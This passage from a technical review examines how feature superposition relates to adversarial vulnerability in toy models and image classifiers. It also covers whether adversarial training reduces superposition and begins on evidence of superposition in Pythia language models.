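The attack also changes other outputs. With the L2 budget, the squared changes to all 100 outputs add up to 25ε², and 5ε² of that comes from the target. Without overlap, the total is at most ε².

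A negative bias and a ReLU can remove small false signals, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can overwhelm the bias by coordinating many small changes to the input. They add that the damage can grow from layer to layer, because one layer's false outputs become inputs to the next.

More training data would not necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues note that the best model for unlimited sparse data still uses superposition. This is because it minimises the average error on inputs that almost never contain such coordinated changes.

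### Attacks on the ReLU output model

To test whether interference helps an attacker, Elhage and colleagues attacked ReLU output models, limiting each perturbation to 10 percent of the average input norm. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error. This worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs were at zero 99 percent of the time and gave no slope to follow. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a vulnerable model look robust. They therefore used the rows of WᵀW to calculate the best attack on each output, then chose the most damaging one.

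Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The derivation suggests this link, because 1/D equals the number of features per dimension when the represented features have unit length and are evenly spread.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with densities from 1 down to 0.1, which gave the models different amounts of superposition. With the 2022 attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

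That attack targets a single output, but the model's loss adds up the errors on all outputs, so Gorton and Lewis used an attack on the total error for their main results. They added a little noise to the input to avoid gradient masking, then took one step in the direction that increased the error fastest. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs.

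Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they suspect that some arrangements are easier to exploit than others with the same number of features per dimension. The ReLU may be part of the reason. In an antipodal pair with zero bias, at least one of the two outputs is always zero, so an attack on the total error can usually disturb only one output per pair. This does not limit an attack on a single output, which would explain why the 2022 attack's results tracked features per dimension so closely.

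Varying the density complicates the comparison because models trained on sparse inputs are also tested on sparse inputs. The models with the most superposition therefore face different test data from the rest. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it. When fewer features are active, more of the ReLUs are closed, so an attack can disturb fewer outputs. The attack budget is a fixed share of the average input norm, so it also shrinks, from about 0.58 at a density of 1 to about 0.18 at a density of 0.1. These arguments address the likely direction of the bias but do not remove it. Gorton and Lewis also saw the same trend in models they trained on attacks, where superposition changed without a change in density.

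A network diagram of one model connects the features that overlap. A clean input activated a few features with little interference between them, while an adversarial version of that input activated many that interfered with each other.

### Predicting attacks on a classifier

In a classification task, a small change to the input can leave the correct answer unchanged, whereas in a reconstruction task any change to the input also changes the correct output. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson et al., ICML, 2026) uses a classification task in which each class has its own block of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The model compresses the inputs linearly into m dimensions, computes a score for each class with a second linear map, and chooses the class with the highest score. An attack succeeds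 only if it changes the model's choice without changing the correct class.

The trained models use approximately the same direction to write a class into the narrow layer and to read it out. To make class j score higher than the correct class i, an attacker has to move h along Wⱼ − Wᵢ. By the same reasoning as before, the best attack changes the inputs of every class k in proportion to

Wₖ · (Wⱼ − Wᵢ)

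Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this formula with three classes in a plane. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, 0.71). For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives −1 for the inputs of class 1, 1 for those of class 2 and 0 for those of class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71) instead, the formula gives −1.41 for its inputs, so the attacker should change them more than the inputs of class 1 or class 2. The best attack differs between the two models because their class directions overlap differently, even though both models have three classes in two dimensions.

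Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted directions with attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the loss while keeping the attack within its budget. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. The match was equally good for the two larger models when they had a ReLU on the outputs. Attacks found by two methods that do not use gradients matched the predictions less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest model.

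An independent team repeated these experiments in 2026 and found similarities of about 1.00 for all three sizes. They attribute the higher figures to letting PGD continue after the model's prediction changed, whereas the original experiments stopped it at that point.

The match between the predicted direction and the one PGD found is by itself weak evidence about superposition. In a linear model, the predicted direction is exactly the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a good search should find it whether or not the classes overlap. The replication confirmed this in models with one dimension per class, where PGD found the predicted direction but the attacks failed.

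### Removing superposition

Better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the model as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. The definition of success almost guarantees this result. A model that has learned the task well without overlap compares the same sums that determine the correct class, so an attack that changes its output also changes the correct answer. The test still isolates the cause, because compressing the classes makes the model's comparison differ from the correct one.

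They also increased the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly under attack, in the original experiments and in the replication.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
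| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Accuracy falls in every column as more classes share each dimension, but the individual figures are less stable than this trend. The replication trained its models four times as long, which made those with two dimensions more robust. It also used a stronger version of PGD, with random starting points and five restarts, which was more effective against most of the models with five dimensions. The original paper describes these settings, but its published code omits them.

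Stevinson and colleagues conclude from their own figures that a wider model is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. The replication supports this only at four classes per dimension. At three there was almost no difference, and at two the narrower model was more robust.

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to keep a direction orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. The formula predicts this because Wₖ · (Wⱼ − Wᵢ) is zero when Wₖ is orthogonal to both Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The result also shows that PGD uses its perturbation budget on features that overlap with the target.

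### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one network often works on another trained separately. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could explain this. Networks trained on similar data may group features in similar ways, which would give them similar weaknesses.

The formula for the best attack contains only dot products, which stay the same when all the directions rotate together. Two models whose directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even if their individual neurons look completely different.

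Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of input data. In the first, inputs were active independently. In the second, classes came in pairs, and an active input in one class switched on an input in its partner. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes tended to be active together. For each kind of data, they trained ten models from different random starting weights and compared all 45 pairs. The transfer rate is the share of attacks on one model that also worked on another. The middle column gives the correlation between two models' overlaps for six classes in two dimensions.

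| Input data | Similarity of overlaps | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

When the data are independent, a model can arrange the classes in many equally good ways, so an attack that exploits one model's arrangement usually fails on a model with a different one. Data with the ring structure fix the order of the classes around the plane, so nearly every attack transfers between models.

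The replication found the same ranking for both measures, but different magnitudes for the paired and ring data, a difference attributed in the replication to different settings. Stevinson and colleagues argue that classes which are often active together become orthogonal because this avoids interference, but in the replication the paired classes did so only when the layer was wide enough. In narrow layers, the partners leaned towards each other and eventually merged onto a shared line, as correlated features did in the 2022 reconstruction models. The geometry can therefore become more predictable even when paired classes still interfere with each other.

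### Image classifiers

The toy classifier receives separate features as inputs, whereas an image classifier has to compute its features from pixels through many layers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and added a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the added layer had between two and ten dimensions. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

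With two dimensions, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horses and raised the one for ships. The overlaps between class directions in the final layer predicted such side effects. For each attack, the researchers calculated how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class, then compared this pattern with the dot products between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have made the two patterns agree by construction. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten.

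Narrowing the layer to two dimensions also cut the vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary images from 89 to 59 percent, so the pattern might have come from the model's poor performance. Results from ResNet-50, an older type of image network, make that unlikely. Its accuracy fell only from 97.2 percent with ten dimensions to 94.5 percent with two, but its correlation still rose from 0.33 to 0.80 as the layer narrowed.

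Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can produce this effect without an explicit narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores and varied the weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Features can therefore have less room than the width of their layer suggests.

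In models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes were similar from one training run to the next, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. This similarity largely disappeared when training started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images. That model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were evenly spaced but in a different order in each run. In that case, shared overlaps between classes would be a poor explanation for why attacks transfer between models, although the earlier layers could still share features.

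All of these tests concern the overlaps between classes in the last layer. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of another image classifier, ResNet18. Adversarial images activated more latents than ordinary ones after every stage they measured. They activated 1.1 times as many after the first layer and 2 to 4 times as many after the third block, depending on the attack. This fits the idea that an attack activates many interfering features and that the effect spreads through the network. But an autoencoder may use more latents simply because an adversarial image produces unfamiliar activations, so the higher count does not establish that interference is the cause.

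### Fragile patterns in the data

A rival explanation traces adversarial examples to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these non-robust features, while robust features survive small changes. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns both kinds because both are useful, and an attacker can alter the non-robust ones without changing anything a person would notice.

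"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment that trains a classifier on deliberately wrong labels. Suppose a researcher slightly alters a picture of a dog until a classifier mistakes it for a cat, then labels it "cat". To a person, every picture in a training set made this way has the wrong label. Yet a new classifier trained on these pictures learns to recognise unaltered ones correctly, so the small alterations must contain some real information about cats.

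Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this result as well. They propose, but do not test, that an attack activates combinations of interfering features that are useful in their own right, and that a new network can learn from them. Stevinson and colleagues distinguish robust from fragile features differently, by how a network stores them. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it orthogonally to everything relevant to the decision and fragile in one that does not.

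The toy models show that an attack can exploit interference without exploiting a real pattern in the data. In the ReLU output model, the features occur independently, so the other 99 features contain no information about the target feature. An attack that changes them works only because the model represents them in directions that overlap with the target's.

A classifier can also be easy to attack when no features overlap. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of 0.05 in every picture of a cat and −0.05 in every picture of a dog. A classifier that uses only this texture, with a neuron reserved for it, is always right on unaltered pictures, but a change of slightly more than 0.05 reverses its answer. The ReLU output model has no comparable feature, because its active features all have the same range of strengths and the model only has to reproduce them.

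Both explanations predict that adversarial examples transfer between networks, so transfer isn't evidence for one over the other. Networks trained on the same data could learn the same fragile patterns, the same overlaps between features, or both.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The toy experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in these settings. Models with superposition are vulnerable to attacks that models without it resist, and the overlaps predict which attacks will work. The experiments do not show that superposition is necessary, as the faint texture example makes clear, and Stevinson and colleagues note the same limit. An attacker exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and superposition may be the main weakness in a network that is short of dimensions but a minor one elsewhere.

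Their image results suggest that overlap between classes was not the main weakness in those networks. With two dimensions in the added layer, the vision transformer classified 57.6 percent of ordinary images correctly and 11.5 percent of attacked ones. With ten dimensions, enough for every class to have its own, the figures were 89.1 and 13.8 percent. Widening the layer greatly reduced the overlaps between classes, but the attack left about 20 percent of the original accuracy in the narrow model and only about 15 percent in the wide one.

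Stevinson and colleagues take the same figures as evidence that reduced capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or noise, rose from 50 to 77 percent, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Both readings are compatible with superposition in earlier layers, which widening the last layer does not remove. Those layers may still store many more features than they have dimensions.

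Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can remove superposition directly from a real network and see whether the attacks stop working. They therefore cannot estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability it causes, though they seriously consider that it may be the primary cause. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives evidence against this from cases in which training on attacks made networks more robust while increasing the estimated number of features they represent.

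## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If overlap between features makes a network easy to attack, training the network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in 2022, but they expected a network with less superposition to represent fewer features. Experiments on toy models have since supported their suggestion, while those on image classifiers have produced conflicting results.

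### Average and worst-case error

Adversarial training adds a step to the ordinary training loop. For each batch of inputs, an attack searches for the changes that increase the loss most within a fixed budget. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed inputs, usually together with the loss on the clean ones:

αL(x) + (1 − α)L(x_adv)

Here x_adv is the changed input, and α is the weight on clean inputs. The attack starts over after every update, so the network can't just learn to resist one fixed set of changes.

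Ordinary training penalises interference only lightly because overlapping features are seldom active together, but an attacker can activate them together. Take two equally important features and one dimension again, and suppose that the features are so rare that at most one is active at a time, at strength v. The attacker can change the input by at most cv in L2 norm, and the error is the difference between the output and the original input.

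If the model stores only feature 1, the best attack adds cv to that feature, which adds c²v² to the squared error. The model also misses feature 2 on half of the active inputs, which adds an average of v²/2 to the squared error. If the model stores an antipodal pair, the attacker can raise one feature by 0.71cv and lower the other by the same amount. Both changes move h in the same direction, by 1.41cv in total, so the squared error is 2c²v². The table gives the average errors in multiples of v².

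| Setting | Clean input | Attacked input | Equal mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store one feature | 0.5 | 0.5 + c² | 0.5 + c²/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 0 | 2c² | c² |

Sharing the dimension doubles the damage from an attack. The antipodal pair still has a lower loss than storing one feature until c reaches 0.71 if the model trains only on attacked inputs, or 1 if it trains on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. In the mixture, an attack of a tenth of the input norm gives the pair a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.505 for one feature. These figures assume fixed weights and no biases, so training could produce a compromise, such as shorter directions.

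Attacks can do more damage to a crowded layer than to one with only antipodal pairs. If we ignore the ReLU, an attack can cause a total squared error of up to 4 times the squared budget for antipodal pairs, and up to 25 times in the earlier example of 100 features in 20 dimensions. Training against moderate attacks should therefore reduce the number of features in a crowded layer long before it breaks up the last pairs.

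### Toy models trained on attacks

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training in 2022. To limit computation, they chose a feature at random and used the formula for the best attack on its output. Superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks of 80 percent of the input norm, which they considered unreasonably large. That figure is close to the thresholds in the two-feature example, although the set-ups differ. They thought stronger attacks might work better, but they prioritized other methods because adversarial training was complex and took a lot of computation.

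Gorton and Lewis returned to the question with their toy models of 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained a second set for 150,000 steps over the same range of densities, giving equal weight to clean inputs and inputs altered by their one-step attack (α = 0.5).

At a given density, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones. This comparison is cleaner than the one between models of different densities, because both models in each pair learned from the same kind of data. But the adversarially trained models still had some superposition, with arrangements of features that Gorton and Lewis found strikingly similar to those in the ordinary models. They were also often more robust than one would expect from their number of features per dimension, perhaps because some arrangements are harder to exploit.

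In one pair of models examined more closely, the average off-diagonal entry of WᵀW, which measures the overlap between two features, was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Under attack, the robust model activated only a few features, much as it did on clean inputs.

The average overlap can halve without any two features moving apart. If 100 features all overlap equally and the model drops 29 of them, leaving the other 71 unchanged, only 71 × 70 of the 100 × 99 off-diagonal entries are still non-zero, so the average roughly halves. The number of features per dimension is also ambiguous, because it depends on the lengths of the directions. Shortening all 100 directions to 0.84 of their original length lowers it by 29 percent, as much as dropping 29 features, although the model still represents all 100.

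As an explanation, Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training minimises interference on average, while adversarial training minimises it in the worst case. They present this as intuition, not as a derivation, and it leaves open whether adversarial training should make a model drop features or rearrange them.

### Which features the robust models drop

Independent researcher Elimadi (2026) counted the dropped features directly in the preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* He used models of the same size and the same equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four sparsities he reports (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90). Shorter directions alone therefore do not explain the fall in features per dimension.

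Elimadi chose these four sparsities from the range in which the robust model consistently drops more features. He left out sparsities of 0.7 and below, where both models drop most features, and of 0.98 and above, where both keep them all. The results show that adversarial training can make a model drop features, but the selection makes it hard to say how general this effect is. He also generated his data in an unusual way, drawing each value between 0 and 1 and setting it to zero if it was below the sparsity threshold. At a sparsity of 0.9, every active feature therefore has a strength between 0.9 and 1.

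Elimadi uses the idea of non-robust features, patterns that a small change can reverse, to explain which features disappear. He built a dataset by multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and treated the 70 weak features as non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity. The ordinary model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

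These amplitudes almost determine the result. A weak feature is one-thirtieth as strong as a strong one, so missing it adds about 1/900 as much squared error. The attack budget was 10 percent of the average input norm, which the strong features dominate. That is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, or about five to seven times a weak feature's largest possible value, so an attacker could erase or imitate any weak feature with a small part of the budget. Since the 30 strong features already compete for 20 dimensions, storing a weak one would give the attacker more overlap to exploit and barely improve performance on clean inputs.

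Weakness also can't explain the result with ordinary data. All the features there had the same distribution, so they were equally robust, yet the adversarially trained model still dropped more of them. The limited number of dimensions, and the fact that overlap does more harm under attack, would be enough to produce that result. Elimadi acknowledges that his dataset only approximates the original idea, which was about patterns that help a classifier choose a class.

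He also reports that dropped features had more interference than kept ones. The kept features' total interference was often near −1, as it would be in an antipodal pair. This evidence is weaker, partly because his printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units with one another, instead of WᵀW, which compares the 100 features. The formula may be a misprint. Even with the correct matrix, his measure adds positive and negative overlaps, which can cancel. It also rescales all the directions before comparing them, including those of dropped features, which have lengths below 0.01 and may be little more than remnants of training.

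### Reconstructing a robust ImageNet network

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version was trained normally, and the other three were trained on attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of each network's four main stages. With the same number of active latents (8, 16 or 32), the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. They had standardised each network's activations first, so a difference in overall scale can't explain the result.

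They take the lower error as a sign of less superposition. More superposition gives an SAE more features to learn and more active features on each input, and makes it harder to tell features apart. They see no other change in the network that could have lowered the error, but other changes could also have this effect.

An SAE's reconstruction error depends on how many features are active at once as well as on how many share the layer. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions. One network uses only 20 features, each with its own dimension, but all 20 are active on every input with varying strengths. Another network uses 200 features, of which five are active at a time. An SAE limited to eight active latents per input can reconstruct the second network's activations but misses much of the activity in the first, even though only the second has superposition.

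Adversarial training may also reduce the amount of information in the activations. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) argues that it compresses both a network's representations and its weights. Simpler activations would be easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Robust networks might discard fine detail that people can't see. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that such detail in ImageNet pictures improves a classifier's accuracy, but that networks trained on pictures without it were more robust. Removing it did not make networks more robust on CIFAR-10, so this explanation may not apply to other datasets.

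Another possibility is that each neuron becomes cleaner while the features stay the same. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer whose inputs are sparse sums of features. They proved that, for certain tasks, ordinary training gives each neuron a large weight for its main feature and a small weight for a great many others, which they call a dense mixture. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates the result as a formula. Leaving out constants, with k active features out of n, the weights of a neuron for feature j are

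Mⱼ + (k/n) Σ Mⱼ′

where Mⱼ is the direction of feature j and the sum runs over all the other features.

The mixture barely changes the neuron's input on clean data. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, each extra weight is 0.005. If 50 features are active with random signs and the input has length one, their contributions mostly cancel and typically change the neuron's input by about 0.005. But the mixture has a length of about 0.5, so an attack of size 0.2 along its direction changes the neuron's input by 0.1, about 20 times as much.

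In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps the main feature. The mechanism closely resembles interference, but it isn't superposition, because Allen-Zhu and Li assume orthogonal features and no more features than dimensions. The mixture comes from how gradient descent adjusts the weights. A network could therefore become more robust and easier to reconstruct without representing fewer features.

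Allen-Zhu and Li also found signs of this in deeper image networks. For most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, while the weights of different neurons had little similarity. Adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights, which makes a high similarity more likely. Still, their theory shows that interference can fall without the network dropping features.

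### An entropy-based count of features

The strongest evidence against a general reduction comes from Bereska and colleagues (2025), who introduced another way to estimate superposition in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train an SAE on a layer's activations, add up each latent's activity over many inputs, and divide it by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ, from which they calculate the number of effective features:

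F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F of about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and count a result above 1 as superposition.

They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this isn't true of linear features in general. The four features with unequal shares still need four orthogonal directions to avoid interference. If a layer with three neurons stored all four, they would be in superposition, but the measure would be 2.6/3, which is below 1. F can also rise from 2.6 to 4 without any new feature if the existing four become equally active. F measures how widely a layer's activity is distributed over the latents, which is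 related to the number of features but not the same.

Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 ReLU output models with 20 features, 5 dimensions and sparsity ranging from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated reference values from the models' own weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations and estimated superposition from the SAEs alone. These estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. The squared Frobenius norm, which works well on a toy model's weights, failed on the SAEs' weights.

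A second test used a small network that had to tell whether a group of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, the estimated number of features stopped growing as the researchers enlarged the dictionary. But with a coefficient of 0.01, the estimate kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting.

These tests support using the measure to compare similar networks. But all the toy models in the validation were trained in the ordinary way and differed mainly in how sparse their features were, so the high correlation does not show that the measure stays accurate when adversarial training changes the strength or distribution of a network's activations.

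### More features on easy tasks, fewer on hard ones

Bereska and colleagues then trained image classifiers on attacks of increasing strength, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes from two to ten and used fully connected and convolutional networks of several sizes. They compared each network's number of effective features with that of an ordinarily trained network.

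| Network or task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | Often more with weak attacks, fewer with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 neurons or filters | Fewer on every task |
| One hidden layer with 512 neurons or 64 filters | More, even with ten classes |
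| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

Filters are the convolutional counterpart of neurons. The first three rows describe multilayer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the same number of classes, the reductions were larger on Fashion-MNIST, the harder dataset.

Width also had a large effect in ResNet-18. At a quarter of the standard width, adversarial training barely changed the overall number of effective features. The deep layers no longer gained any, and the early layers still lost some, though fewer than before. At twice the standard width, the overall number rose sharply. This trend is based on only four widths.

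Bereska and colleagues group the results into two regimes. When a task is easy or a network is large, the network has room for additional features that help it resist attacks. When the task is hard or the network is small, it drops features. They conclude that superposition can't be the simple cause of vulnerability that the 2022 results suggested, since robustness sometimes increased with the number of effective features.

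They acknowledge that several of their observations do not fit this account. They can't explain why moderate attacks sometimes increase the number of features and stronger ones reduce it, or why some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The first layer lost the most features in fully connected networks, while the second lost the most in convolutional ones.

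### How far to trust the count

The measure inherits the weaknesses of SAEs. Bereska and colleagues say their counts depend on the L1 coefficient and dictionary size, and that training a second SAE on the same network may give a different result. Latents with no role in the network can raise the count, and poor reconstruction can lower it. They also assume that features lie along fixed directions and contribute independently, and real networks violate these assumptions. For these reasons, they recommend using the measure only to compare networks, not to count features.

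Even comparisons can mislead if adversarial training changes the scale of the activations. Bereska and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 0.1 for every network and mention no standardisation like Gorton and Lewis's. With their loss, if a latent's column has length one, the SAE sets the latent to zero when its signal is below 0.05. A signal of 0.04 would give zero, but if adversarial training doubled all the activations, the signal would be 0.08 and the latent would be 0.03. The count would rise although the network had the same features in the same directions.

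Another problem is that Bereska and colleagues combined the counts from clean and attacked inputs to estimate the effect of adversarial training. Attacks can activate additional latents, as Gorton and Lewis found in ResNet18, so part of an increase in the counts could come from the attacks rather than from a change in the network. Bereska and colleagues also plot the two kinds of input separately. The gap between them is sometimes negligible and sometimes large, so this problem probably affects some results more than others.

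### Reconciling the results

Differences in task difficulty and capacity could account for much of the disagreement. The toy models were clearly short of room, with 100 features to fit into 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes, while the ResNet-18 that gained features in its deep layers had only ten. The account by Bereska and colleagues therefore implies reductions in both of Gorton and Lewis's experiments.

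The ReLU output model also cannot show the kind of increase that Bereska and colleagues propose. Its features are the coordinates of its input, so it can keep or drop them but can't add others. A classifier can learn several features for recognising the same class, such as a shoe's sole, laces and outline, so an attacker has to change more than one of them to alter the answer. Such additional features could make a network more robust even if some overlapped.

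The choice of measure could matter just as much. In the example of a layer with 100 dimensions, replacing 20 features that are always active with 200 that are rarely active would lower the error of an SAE with eight latents, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. If the features within each network are equally active overall, the same change would raise F from 20 to 200, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more superposition. Both groups studied a ResNet-18, but nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same robust networks, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measures rather than the networks.

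The number of effective features can also increase without superposition. The adversarial results are mostly ratios to an ordinarily trained network. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 50 effective features to 100, the ratio would be two, but each feature could still have its own dimension. This could easily happen in a wide network that only has to distinguish two classes. The increases are therefore good evidence that adversarial training does not always simplify a network, but weaker evidence that robust networks can have more interference.

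The results support a narrower claim than the 2022 prediction. When a toy model has too few dimensions for its features, adversarial training reduces superposition, at least partly by dropping features. In image classifiers, it can raise or lower the estimated number of features, and none of these experiments directly measured how much the features overlap.

The final layer would allow a more direct test. As Stevinson and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a classifier reads its classes along the rows of its final weight matrix, so finding these directions does not require an SAE. Researchers could train the same classifier with and without attacks, using fewer dimensions than classes, and compare the dot products between those rows. Because the number of classes is fixed, any fall in overlap would have to come from shorter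 or rearranged directions. The test would not show what happens in earlier layers.

### The cost of training on attacks

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a ResNet-34 trained without it classified more than 80 percent of ordinary images correctly but none under attack. With adversarial training, accuracy was more than 42 percent under attack and just over 65 percent on ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis argue that such a loss is unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability to attack, because a robust network then has to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides.

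The attacks also make training much slower. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Bereska and colleagues used 10 steps per update for CIFAR-10 and 40 for the simpler datasets, so each update took roughly 11 or 41 times as much computation as an ordinary one. An L1 penalty on the activations adds almost no computation, although it too can make a network lose features.

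Even a researcher who accepts these drawbacks may have to deal with superposition. Gorton and Lewis's robust toy models had fewer features per dimension, but those features still overlapped, so listing them from activations alone would require a method such as an SAE.

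## What toy models show about large language models

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself, the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples would probably carry over from their toy models to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and the sudden jumps during training. Their best argument for the toy models at the time was that the results fitted what researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons. Researchers have since looked for superposition in language models more directly.

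### Shared neurons in early layers

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made one of the first such searches. They trained sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons to detect a property of the text. They probed for more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people.

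The clearest evidence came from 21 two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to a phrase but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that did so almost perfectly. But on a larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest responses would not have revealed this, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text were to parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

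A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security", and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 separates the phrase from the rest. Some other inputs activated the real neurons more strongly than "social security" did, but the sum of three neurons still separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Two-word phrases suit this kind of code because only one can end at a given position in a text, so two such features are never active together.

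Gurnee and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of superposition in the weights. They worked out an idealised way to encode many phrases in two dimensions, which needs large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination was much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, which they took as a sign of more superposition in the early layers.

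Some features seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron was active almost only on French text. Setting it to zero increased the loss on French by an average of 8 percent in the smallest model, while setting one neuron to zero in the largest model increased it by only 0.2 percent. This mixture of shared and dedicated neurons resembles the toy models, in which frequent and important features tend to keep their own dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they could not prove that any neuron was monosemantic, because a very rare second meaning would be hard to find.

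A property can need several neurons without being in superposition. A probe for athletes, for example, might combine one neuron for footballers with another for baseball players, each with a single meaning. The phrase neurons are better evidence of superposition because each has several meanings and their combination identifies one. They rule out the simplest alternative, that the best-matching neuron for each phrase responds only to that phrase. But the study did not count features, so it did not show directly that any layer represents more features than it has neurons.

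### The output layer and scaling laws

We don't have a list of the features in a language model, but we can work around this by using the model's output layer. This layer, called the language-model head, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final activation vector. If we treat each token as a feature, the rows are feature directions that we can read from the weights.

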